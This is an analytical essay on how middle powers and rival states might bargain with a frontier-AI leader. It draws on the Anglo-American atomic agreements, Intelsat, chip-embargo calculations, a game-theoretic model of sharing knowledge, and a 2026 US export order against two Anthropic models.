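Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A government short of money could similarly trade its leverage over AI for a few years of cheap access.

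One safeguard is a cap on how much anyone can sign away. Forethought suggests about 10% of a person's eventual claim on future resources, but a cap would also work surprisingly well between great powers. Suppose the two sides put a tenth of the 10,000 units into a common pool and shared it equally, leaving the winner with 9,500 and the loser with 500. At even odds, each would value this deal as highly as a guaranteed 2,179 units, compared with 100 without a deal. A leader with a 99% chance of winning would still narrowly prefer it to racing, though it would have rejected an equal split long before its odds got that high. A weaker party that starts bargaining late should therefore probably ask for a small guaranteed share instead of half.

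Another safeguard is to let a party out of a deal that was clearly a mistake when signed. Courts already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress or unconscionable terms, and Forethought would allow broader grounds for deals about future resources. The parties could also agree in advance to let a particular future AI model decide whether the deal was badly conceived.

This is harder between states. The winner will want to be released from any deal that obliges it to share, and will have a strong incentive to claim that the deal was a mistake from the start when it only regrets it now. Someone the winner cannot control would have to judge that claim. An AI arbiter would be useful only if the winner could neither alter it nor ignore its decisions.

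Others proposed different bargains. Replying to Forethought and finm's *[Linkpost] Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles of exchange and leaving fair terms for wiser people to work out later. This would avoid many early mistakes, but the winner might be the one who interprets the principles. Another reader, OscarD, preferred a jointly built superintelligence to a world divided into two camps that might threaten or fight each other. Michael Dickens argued that if the United States and China can cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to do so safely.

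### Why an expiry date brings the problem back

A deal could also be temporary. Forethought suggests that a first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to renegotiate near the end of that period. Its precedent is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. The founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat also began with an interim agreement.

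The problem is that the later negotiation takes place after most of the uncertainty has gone. Suppose two powers agree on an equal split at even odds, and when the agreement expires, one of them has a 95% chance of winning. The other can then get at most 3,690 units, or nothing if its rival is certain to win. It is like someone whose health insurer can set a new price after a diagnosis. Forethought acknowledges that new terms would reflect the new balance of power, and that much of the benefit of a longer deal would be lost.

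An approaching expiry date could also undermine the agreement. Each side knows that its share in the next deal will depend on its strength when the current one runs out, so each has a reason to race for a better position. If each expects the other to race, the deal may break down well before it expires.

A review is less dangerous than an expiry date if the old terms continue until both sides agree to change them. The weaker party can then refuse worse terms without losing the protection it already has. But either side can also block the correction of a real mistake.

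A temporary deal would be safer if the balance of power stayed the same. Forethought considers an arrangement in which both sides grow in proportion and retaliate against small breaches, so that neither gets far enough ahead to dictate the next terms. Each side would need to see how strong the other is, value future cooperation highly, and be confident that no single breach could be decisive. Forethought doubts this balance would be stable, because a country might secretly build up the technologies it needed to break away.

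## Two earlier bargains with a technological leader

In 1941 Britain led the world in research on the atomic bomb. By 1943 it was asking the United States to let it back into a project that American officials thought they could finish alone. In 1964 the countries of Western Europe joined Intelsat, a satellite consortium that the United States dominated, and seven years later they signed an agreement that removed much of that dominance. In both cases the weaker side bargained with a friendly leader over a new technology. But Britain lost leverage while it hesitated, whereas the Americans expected Europe to gain leverage over time.

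### Britain loses its lead

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, the scientists who advised the British government on uranium, concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. According to an official statement of August 1945, in Papers Past's *BRITAIN'S PART*, the scientists saw "a reasonable chance" of having one before the war ended. The American project lagged behind. The head of its uranium committee had locked the British reports in a safe, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why nobody was acting on them.

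That October, Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their efforts or even run them jointly. Churchill did not reply until December, and then gave only a general assurance that he was willing to collaborate. British officials worried about American security, although a Soviet spy had already passed on the MAUD report. They also feared that the United States would turn isolationist after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. The MAUD Committee thought that the full-scale plants would have to be in the United States, but the two programmes stayed separate, and Britain never tested what terms it could have obtained while it was ahead.

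After Pearl Harbor, the American project received far more money and soon overtook the British one. On 30 July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British work, warned Churchill that the work was "a dwindling asset" and that "unless we capitalise it quickly, we shall be outstripped". Britain still had a real contribution to make to a merger, he wrote, but soon it would have "little or none".

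The warning came too late, because Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had already decided they no longer needed British help. In October they persuaded Roosevelt to develop the bomb independently. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, saw no reason to share more than necessary when the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work". In December Roosevelt agreed to give Britain only the information it could use during the war.

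Britain retaliated by no longer sending scientists to America. This slowed some of the work there, but the Americans responded by ending all exchange of information. British officials then estimated what it would take to build a bomb alone. A plant to enrich uranium might cost £50 million, a reactor in Canada could take five years, and the whole project would need about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel. The bomb would probably come too late to affect the war in Europe. The officials in charge unanimously recommended trying again for American cooperation. In terms of Powell's model, Britain's threat to break off was weak because it could secure very little by doing so.

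### A veto over an American weapon

Britain regained some of what it had lost because the Americans still wanted a few of its scientists, and because Churchill could appeal directly to Roosevelt. By March 1943 Bush and Conant had decided that the physicist James Chadwick and one or two colleagues would be useful enough to justify showing them weapon design secrets. In May Roosevelt agreed that the project should be joint, but Churchill spent much of July complaining that American officials were obstructing it. On 19 August the two leaders signed the Quebec Agreement.

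The United States and Britain agreed to pool their resources and never to use the atomic bomb against each other. Neither country would use it against anyone else, or pass information about it to others, without the other's consent. The American president could restrict Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war. A Combined Policy Committee with American, British and Canadian members would oversee the project.

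The consent clause gave Britain a veto over the use of the bomb, which looks like a structural concession. But the United States held the bombs and the plants that made them, so Britain could not have stopped a president who ignored the clause. Britain never tested the veto. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, found only minor discussion in London before Britain consented to the bomb's use in 1945, and that discussion concerned the proper form of consent. Churchill initialled the consent on 1 July, and the committee agreed three days later to record the decision.

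The promised exchange of information depended on American goodwill. According to the history blog Nuclear Secrecy, the Americans kept the British almost entirely out of Hanford, the plutonium production site, and Chadwick visited it only once. The agreement was vague enough for General Leslie Groves, the project's director, to keep limiting what each scientist could see. The Combined Policy Committee met only eight times in two years.

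The Quebec Agreement also constrained Britain. In 1944 the Americans learned that the British had secretly promised to share nuclear information with France after the war, in return for the use of French patents. The United States and Canada objected that this violated the agreement, and Britain broke its promise to France.

Britain's most durable gain was its scientists' experience at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, where four of them led groups. They would keep what they had learned even if the Americans later refused to tell them more. This was the closest Britain came to a structural concession that would survive the war.

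In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park. The text, in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), provided for full collaboration after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper, the United States could not end cooperation without British consent. But Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Churchill lost office that July. When a British representative mentioned the memorandum in June, the Americans could not find their copy. Someone had apparently misfiled it, not knowing that "Tube Alloys" was the code name for atomic work. London sent a photocopy, but Groves doubted that it was genuine.

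### Why the Americans ended cooperation

In November 1945 Truman and Clement Attlee, the new prime minister, promised "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. In a separate memorandum, their officials limited this to basic scientific research and agreed to replace mutual consent with "prior consultation". The following April, Truman told Attlee that the United States had no obligation to help Britain build an atomic energy plant. On 1 August he signed the McMahon Act, which from January 1947 prevented America's allies from receiving atomic information. The British scientists still in the United States could no longer see papers they had written days before.

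Secrecy is at best a partial explanation for the broken promise. Congress passed the Act without knowing about the wartime agreements, and a promise that almost nobody knows about is easy to break. But Truman knew about the Quebec Agreement and had refused to help before the Act became law. When the congressional committee on atomic energy learned of the British veto in May 1947, there was an uproar, and Truman came under intense pressure to remove it. If Roosevelt had told Congress about the agreement in 1943, the veto would probably have been removed sooner.

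A spy scandal also made it politically impossible for American officials to share information with Britain. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, defected in Canada in 1945, and the investigation that followed led to the conviction of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in Montreal. But the Americans had also cut Britain off in 1942, when there was no spy scandal and Roosevelt was still president. Both times, they had come to need British help much less, which fits the commitment problem. Still, a president as close to Churchill as Roosevelt might have kept more of the bargain after the war.

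The dispute over uranium is a better test of whether leverage mattered, because Britain's position had improved. During the war Britain needed no ore, so the United States took all the ore from the Congo's mines. Afterwards both countries wanted it. In 1946, while Washington was refusing technical help, Chadwick and Groves agreed to divide the ore equally.

Uranium was also part of the bargain that replaced the Quebec Agreement in January 1948. Britain let the United States have the Congo's output for 1948 and 1949 and gave up its veto under the consent clause, in return for a limited amount of technical information. The Americans were still willing to trade for ore that Britain could withhold, but Britain gained little by giving up a veto it could not have enforced.

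Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Its scientists drew on what they had learned in the Manhattan Project, although they had gaps in areas such as plutonium metallurgy, and they tested a bomb in October 1952. In 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act, and the two governments resumed nuclear cooperation under the Mutual Defence Agreement. The wartime promises had not achieved this, but by 1958 Britain had its own weapons programme and something to offer in exchange.

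Britain would probably have obtained better terms if it had answered Roosevelt's letter at once. But a promise made in 1941 could have failed in 1946 for the same reasons the later promises did. To keep its share, Britain would have needed an asset it could retain if the promise failed, such as a production plant in Canada.

### Intelsat's interim terms

In early 1964 only the United States had launched communications satellites. American officials expected European countries to need several years to launch any, and many more to offer a competing system. In the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), they wrote that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years. They expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation, perhaps in return for letting Comsat, the private company Congress had authorised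 to build the system, manage it in the meantime.

This was an American prediction of what the Europeans would want. An interim agreement also suited the United States, which wanted satellites in service quickly and had not yet worked out its own position on a permanent organisation. By March 1964, American officials were showing a draft interim agreement to European governments.

The Europeans were firmer about negotiating together. They had formed a conference to agree on a common policy towards the United States, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *European Conference on Satellite Communications*. The State Department's legal adviser reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that Comsat preferred to deal with each country separately. The conference rejected this on 14 March, and nine days later Washington said it would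 send a delegation to Europe.

The Europeans had some leverage because the United States wanted a single global system and thought their participation would help make it commercially viable. But the terms they accepted left the Americans in charge. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gave each participant votes in proportion to its share of the costs. Comsat had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The other participants together had 39%, so no decision could pass without Comsat, which also managed the system.

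Comsat still needed 12.5 votes from other members for major decisions, such as choosing the type of satellite or setting charges. The European members together held 30.5 votes. If they all opposed a proposal, it would fail, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them. But if the committee had not agreed within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes for many decisions about the first satellites, so a united Europe could only delay those decisions if the other three members all supported Comsat.

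The United States would also have kept control after new members joined, because the agreement limited newcomers to a combined 17%, which would have left Comsat with at least 50.6%.

The Europeans' main gain was a timetable for new negotiations. The committee had to report on a permanent organisation by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months. Any permanent agreement had to give every member a chance to help set general policy. But the interim terms would stay in force until a new agreement replaced them, so the United States could keep its position by refusing to agree.

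### What the permanent agreement changed

Six years into the interim arrangements, Intelsat was still "very much a creature of the United States", in the words of an oral history from COMSAT History. The conference on permanent terms opened in February 1969, and European governments again met beforehand to coordinate, as a minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1969). Governments signed the new agreement in August 1971, and it came into force in February 1973. The table compares the interim terms with the main terms of the new agreement, as set out in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

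| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| American voting power | 61% at the start | Depends on use of the system, with a limit of 40% on the board |
| Can the United States block a decision alone? | Yes | Not if all the other board members support it |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979 at the latest, under a director general from the end of 1976 at the latest |
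| Body in which each state has one vote | None | Assembly of Parties |

An important decision could pass the new board in two ways. The first required the support of four governors with two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40% could block it alone. The second required the support of all but three governors, however many votes those three had, so the United States would need at least three allies to block it. This changed who had control, because the other members could now overrule the United States if they voted together.

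The Americans still got some of what they wanted. According to the US briefing paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, they had proposed in October 1967 to keep Comsat as manager, at least for the time being, and to create an annual assembly of little importance. Comsat stayed on, but only for a transitional period. The assembly was formally Intelsat's principal body, but it would normally meet only every two years, and on general policy it could mostly just give its views.

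Members could also set up their own satellite systems, so the Europeans had secured the freedom to build an alternative to the American-led one. Members had to consult Intelsat first, and for international public services they had to discuss whether their plans would cause it significant economic harm, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. An American official had earlier advised voting against a proposal to allow regional systems without approval from Intelsat's governing body, according to a memo in the National Archives.

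It is less clear that Europe's own satellites gave it the leverage to win these terms. In 1966 another minister told Parliament that European governments were studying how to acquire the technology (Hansard, 1966). Russo, in a history of Europe's space programme, writes that the European Space Research Organisation began its first study late that year and approved a development programme only about five years later, with the aim of having a working system in the 1980s. Europe therefore had little hardware to use as leverage when it signed the agreement in 1971.

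The prospect of a separate European system may still have mattered, since the Americans wanted to keep a single global one. Intelsat had also grown. The interim agreement began with a list of 19 prospective members, and more than 60 states had joined the permanent agreement by the time it came into force. The United States therefore had more governments to satisfy, and many of them had reason to want a vote that did not depend on their share of the costs.

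### When to settle early

The two cases suggest that a weaker party should settle early if its leverage is declining but can wait if its leverage is growing. Britain needed to secure a lasting share of control before the Americans caught up. The Europeans could accept poor terms in 1964 because they had a date for renegotiation and had reason to expect a stronger position by then. But they still joined at the start, negotiated as a group and gained a part in running the system while they worked on one of their own.

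Britain in effect got a similar review in November 1945, when Truman and Attlee revisited the wartime promises, and it came away with weaker ones. Intelsat, which Forethought cites as a precedent for temporary deals, is therefore encouraging only for a weaker party that expects to become stronger.

Two cases cannot establish a general rule, especially when both involve the United States and its allies. Intelsat was a much easier test than the bomb because the United States could give up control of a telephone and television network without endangering itself, and change came slowly enough for several rounds of negotiation. Even the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only until the Soviet test of 1949, so neither case shows how a state with a lasting decisive lead would treat its partners.

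It can also be hard to tell whether leverage is growing or shrinking. Britain's leverage declined from 1941 to 1946, then recovered as it built its own weapons. Anderson warned of the decline nine months after Roosevelt proposed a joint effort, and by then the Americans no longer wanted one.

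## What weaker parties can withhold, and what the leader can withhold from them

After the Second World War, Britain could still bargain over the Congo's uranium because the United States wanted the ore and Britain could hold some of it back. A country bargaining over AI needs something that the leader cannot quickly replace and that the country can withhold without doing itself serious harm. The second condition is harder to meet, because the states that supply American AI companies also depend on the United States for software, export markets and military protection.

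### Chips, memory and the machines that make them

The chips that run frontier models depend on suppliers in several countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, including the ones designed by the American company Nvidia. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors. A chip factory takes years to build, so a leader that lost any of these suppliers would have to rely for a long time on the chips and equipment it already had.

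An embargo would also hurt the suppliers. American companies are among their largest customers, and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all rely on American military power. ASML's machines contain American components, and American firms make other tools that every advanced chip factory uses. Washington could respond to an embargo by withholding parts and servicing, which might make it hard for a country that had stopped selling chips to keep producing them.

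### What an embargo on new chips would do

Suppose the leader's compute would have grown 2.5-fold a year, but all its suppliers stop delivering chips on the same day. The leader keeps everything it has installed, so its compute stays constant. After six months it has 63% of the compute it would otherwise have had (1 divided by the square root of 2.5), and after a year it has 40%.

The table compares this with two weaker measures. In one, the embargo stops only half the new chips. In the other, the suppliers withhold chipmaking equipment, so existing factories keep making chips for the leader but cannot increase their output.

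| Leader's compute, compared with no embargo | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| Half the new chips | 82% | 70% | 58% |
| No new chipmaking equipment | 92% | 77% | 45% |

An embargo slows the growth of the leader's compute but doesn't reduce what it already has. Even under the complete cut-off, the leader has enough to keep running its best models and training new ones. An equipment embargo hardly matters for the first six months, but after two years it does more damage than losing half the new chips.

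The leader could also reduce the embargo's effect. If it had three months' supply of chips in storage, it would have 50% of its expected compute after a year instead of 40%. It could also move chips from serving customers to research. A developer that used a third of its compute for research could triple that share by no longer serving customers, and its research would then have as many chips as planned for about 14 months. But it would lose its revenue, and those customers might include the countries that had imposed the embargo.

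How much the delay matters depends on who else is getting chips. A rival with half the leader's compute, still growing 2.5-fold a year, would catch up about nine months after the leader's supply stopped. If the rival were also cut off, or were far behind, the leader would lose time but might keep its lead. A chip supplier's threat is therefore strongest when the race is close and the supplier is willing to keep selling to the rival.

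### Minerals, sites and power

China refines most of the world's rare earths and gallium, which gives it most of the leverage over critical minerals. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare-earth exports. Within weeks, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China won a concession, but only for a fixed period, and either side could reimpose its controls.

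Losing these minerals would hurt American carmakers and arms manufacturers as well as chipmakers, so the threat is powerful but hard to limit to chips. Using it encourages other countries to open their own mines and refineries. Chips also need only small amounts of most of these materials, so a stockpile can last a long time.

Data centres need land, a grid connection and a lot of electricity, and a country with spare power can offer all three. Forethought suggests that middle powers build secure data centres with frontier AI companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. The companies would also benefit, because capacity abroad would strengthen their position in disputes with the US government. If a country refuses to host a data centre, it loses the investment and does the developer little harm if the developer can build elsewhere. The country has more leverage once the data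 centre is full of chips and running on the country's electricity.

Few countries may be able to make this offer on a large scale. One reader of Forethought's plan replied that most middle powers are poorly placed for a massive construction programme, even once they understand the stakes. The reader also wondered whether these countries would remain a bloc if only some of them had much compute.

### Customers, capital and market access

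Any country can stop buying American AI, and a bloc of rich countries doing so together would deprive the developers of a lot of revenue. But the bloc's own firms would lack tools that their competitors still had. While chips are scarce, the developers might also replace much of the lost revenue by selling the same computing capacity to other customers.

Forethought also proposes that middle powers invest billions or trillions of dollars in the leading AI companies once they go public, in return for guarantees of access. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. A 5% stake would cost about $48 billion. An investor has the most leverage before it pays. Buying existing shares on the market gives the company no money, so a government that wanted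 a guarantee would have to buy new shares directly from the company. The US government can also block foreign investments on national security grounds.

A large market can also set conditions of entry. The European Union's AI Act applies to American developers that want European customers, and complying may require them to change how they build their models. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that this kind of leverage is running out. He says such rules work best the first time, while officials can settle the details without much political attention, and AI is now too prominent for that. He expects that when a European rule becomes burdensome, developers will use their own economic weight and ask the US administration to help them avoid it. He also doubts that the Act's transparency requirements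 add much to those in California's SB 53.

### Legal authority over developers

The United States has far more legal leverage over the leading developers than anyone else because they are on its territory, but this leverage has limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models "for any lawful purpose", and Kahn reports that it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons as well as surveillance. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the supply-chain-risk designation barred defence contractors from using them on government work. Anthropic still did not give in, and the Pentagon had to look for other suppliers.

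Britain could also take over companies registered there. A reader of Forethought's plan pointed out that these include Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, and the chip designer Arm, and called taking them over a "nuclear option". The government could seize DeepMind's offices, but it could not make the researchers stay or take control of Google's data centres in America. A takeover would also give other companies a good reason to leave Britain.

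### Turning to the other great power

Under Forethought's plan, the middle powers would turn to China if the United States refused them access to frontier AI, because China is the only other country that can offer it.

This would hurt the leader more than an ordinary embargo, since it would slow the leader down while speeding up its rival. It could also do the ally serious harm. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would give up American protection against the country they were now supplying, and would depend on Beijing's promises instead of Washington's.

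The threat is also weaker if Washington does not mind China having the chips. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, complaining that it wanted to export advanced AI chips to China while denying Britain the best American models. In that case, threatening to let China have chipmaking equipment might work better, because the equipment would help China make its own chips.

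### Why the threat to enter the race has value

A weaker party could also try to build frontier AI itself. Even if it would probably lose the race, the leader might offer it something in return for staying out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models this bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

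In the model, two states accumulate knowledge of AI, and one starts ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research sometimes produces a discovery, and sometimes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed in every period.

The leader can offer a deal. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, and in return the laggard does no research, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the deal ends and they race. If both keep to the deal, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents.

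Whether both sides will accept depends on the size of the gap. One example in the paper gives these results:

- With a gap of one discovery, the laggard refuses, because it has a good chance of winning.
- With a gap of two, both accept.
- With a gap of three or more, the leader refuses, because it has little fear of losing.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In the example, a distant laggard keeps racing because research is worthwhile even if it has no hope of reaching transformative AI first. Each period of research costs it 1 unit, plus an expected 0.25 from its own accidents. It makes a discovery in 40% of periods, and each discovery brings it 0.45 units in every later period. Future benefits lose 5% of their value for each period of waiting, so a discovery is worth 8.55 units when it is made. A period of research therefore brings in 3.42 units on average, at a cost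 of 1.25.

Sharing a discovery lowers the leader's payoff by the same 8.55 units, because it must split a benefit it previously had to itself. If it refuses, it keeps those units but starts a race. Against a distant laggard, the race lowers the leader's payoff by only about 6 units more than continuing to share would, since the laggard's own discoveries erode the leader's advantage almost as quickly. That is less than the 8.55 units it keeps, so the leader refuses. Against a close laggard, the leader might also lose the race. Losing is worth about 95 units less than winning in present value, so a small chance of it is enough to make the leader share.

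Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 units per period to 1, the leader refuses to share, whatever the size of its lead. But if everyday AI discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even when the leader offers it nothing.

### Why sharing can work when payment fails

In some cases, the leader can keep the laggard out of the race only by sharing knowledge, because a deal based on money alone would collapse. If the laggard takes money and does no research, the gap widens with every discovery the leader makes. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to race, and the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing shortly before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the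 two sides never make the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race.

Payment fails in this way when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. If discoveries come slowly, the laggard may be content with many years of payments. For some parameter values in the model, payment works where sharing does not.

Sharing can also continue despite some secrecy. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The deal can still hold if accidents are likely or damaging, or if transformative AI is so distant that cheating would not be worthwhile. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. This can break down if the leader has the bad luck to make no discoveries for a while and the gap closes.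 The leader then has nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a text that banned the spread of nuclear weapons but offered other countries no help with civilian technology. Other countries objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, according to a 1958 American intelligence estimate. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967, and the final treaty committed its members to the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

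The treaty may not be the only reason countries held back from building nuclear weapons. American security guarantees also discouraged allies from building them, and some research finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue a bomb. Some scholars deny that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint. But the objectors won better terms from states that already had the bomb, which is encouraging for countries that fall behind in AI.

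In the model, the leader does not share its final discovery, and losing the race harms the laggard in every period from then on. Sharing earlier discoveries makes the laggard better off while it waits, but does not protect it once the leader has won. A weaker party that wanted protection would have to demand something else in return for staying out of the race.

It would also need a believable plan for getting in. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build a competitive frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, and that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. In an interview with Tom Reed, recorded on 19 June 2026, he said that the G7 countries other than the United States, together with Australia, South Korea and the rest of Europe, could afford this. But he thought no finance ministry would pay for it, because it has no business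 case and the United States could obstruct it.

The project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, and Washington could block their export. It would also need American coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, at least until it had built its own. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can always do research if it is willing to pay. Its threat to enter the race is much weaker if it needs the leader's chips and software to do so. China, with its own developers and a growing chip industry, is closer to the model's laggard than any American ally.

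### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, America's allies learned how easily Washington could cut off their access to frontier AI. A Commerce Department letter banning foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday, three days after the models' release. The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

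Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. If those results are right, the order denied allies a useful tool without keeping that capability from anyone.

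Access came back in stages. On 26 June only some American organisations regained Mythos 5. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, describe them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, the day after the controls ended. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and a share of its compute for government research.

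Foreign governments had little part in the talks over the restrictions. The Next Web (2026) reports that the European Union had to ask the White House for access because Anthropic could not grant it. Wingrove and Metz describe talks between Anthropic executives and the Commerce Department, and report that American officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

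### How allied governments reacted

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, blamed nobody for the cut-off but warned against relying too heavily on certain models. He said that Canada and others would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify" (Fortune, 2026). A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026).

France went further on 16 June, when its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the country would adopt a model based on technology from Mistral, a French AI company. He also said that the domestic intelligence service had chosen a French firm to replace Palantir, an American data company (Kim 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). In Britain, the former armed forces minister Al Carns called for the country to develop its own cutting-edge AI. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's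 Fable 5 AI models* quotes him as saying that British hospitals had been piloting the Anthropic model when it disappeared.

These governments were trying to depend less on the United States, which is different from threatening to withhold something from it. Reducing dependence takes years, and switching to Mistral does not give France a frontier model. But being less dependent could make later threats more credible, since a country with a tolerable alternative loses less if Washington retaliates.

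The order hurt the United States too. The heads of Nvidia, Adobe and other American technology companies pressed the administration to restore access, and some American firms began signing backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argues that the cut-off undermined the government's plan to persuade the world to adopt American AI.

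Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. He recalls that foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology and remained distrustful even after the Obama administration added safeguards. By 2026, about 46 countries were putting public money into some 135 AI projects of their own. Each time the United States cuts off access, it gives these countries another reason to continue.

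### Leicht's objection

Leicht thinks middle powers cannot realistically control how the United States develops frontier AI and should stop trying. He criticizes AI safety advocates for asking these countries to use regulation, treaties and pressure on Washington to reduce risks for everyone.

He thinks no American government would let foreigners dictate its AI policy, since resisting them would be strategically important and popular at home. Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed that middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He credits them with being honest about how much pressure would be necessary. But the plan leaves participants no way to back down, and it offers a large reward to any country that deserts the others.

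Leicht accepts that countries with a strong position in the semiconductor supply chain have "real leverage", but thinks using it would be economically suicidal. Washington could also retaliate in areas unrelated to AI, with tariffs or by withholding intelligence. For European governments that need American help over Ukraine, such retaliation could matter more than access to any model.

Leicht thinks middle powers should pursue their own interests instead. They should protect themselves against the misuse of AI and secure a place in the American-led supply chain by making things that stay scarce when intelligence is cheap. An AI might design a new drug, for example, but someone still has to test and manufacture it. European, Japanese and South Korean firms are good at this kind of work, and American dependence on them would give their countries some protection. He concedes that this hedge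 is imperfect, because the United States would keep the stronger position and have a reason to rebuild its own industry.

Forethought is more hopeful about what the leader might concede. It argues that the United States would give up little if superintelligence were designed to respect other countries' sovereignty. Americans could still become as rich as they liked and protect themselves. They would lose the ability to dominate other countries, but Forethought doesn't think that is an important American goal. In return, those countries would cooperate economically and leave American data centres alone.

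That argument is too optimistic about how Washington would see the trade. In June the US government was unwilling to leave a commercial model in foreign hands while it investigated one report of a bypass. It would probably be much more reluctant to accept a permanent limit on its most powerful technology, even if the limit blocked only things it didn't want to do.

Leicht's objection is strongest against attempts to stop or redesign American AI development. It is weaker against trading chips or electricity for access, which he supports himself. He and Forethought both want middle powers to host data centres and build up their industries. Forethought also wants them to prepare to supply China if Washington refuses, while Leicht wants them to stay in the American alliance.

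Leicht and Forethought also disagree about when middle powers should bargain. Leicht thinks these countries might regain influence over AI development if they first became stronger by pursuing their national interests. Forethought thinks they should start bargaining now, before the United States pulls further ahead.

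## Shared governance, weight escrow and chips on foreign soil

A weaker party that decides to use its leverage still has to choose what to ask for. Some arrangements look like shared control but leave the leader free to do as it likes. Britain's veto over the atomic bomb was one, because the United States held the bombs. Three questions help to tell whether a concession really transfers control:

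- Who could act tomorrow without the leader's consent? Acting might mean running a model, blocking its release or switching off a data centre. A right to be consulted is useless once the leader stops consulting.
- How fast could the leader undo the concession? The weaker party needs enough time to notice and respond while it still has leverage.
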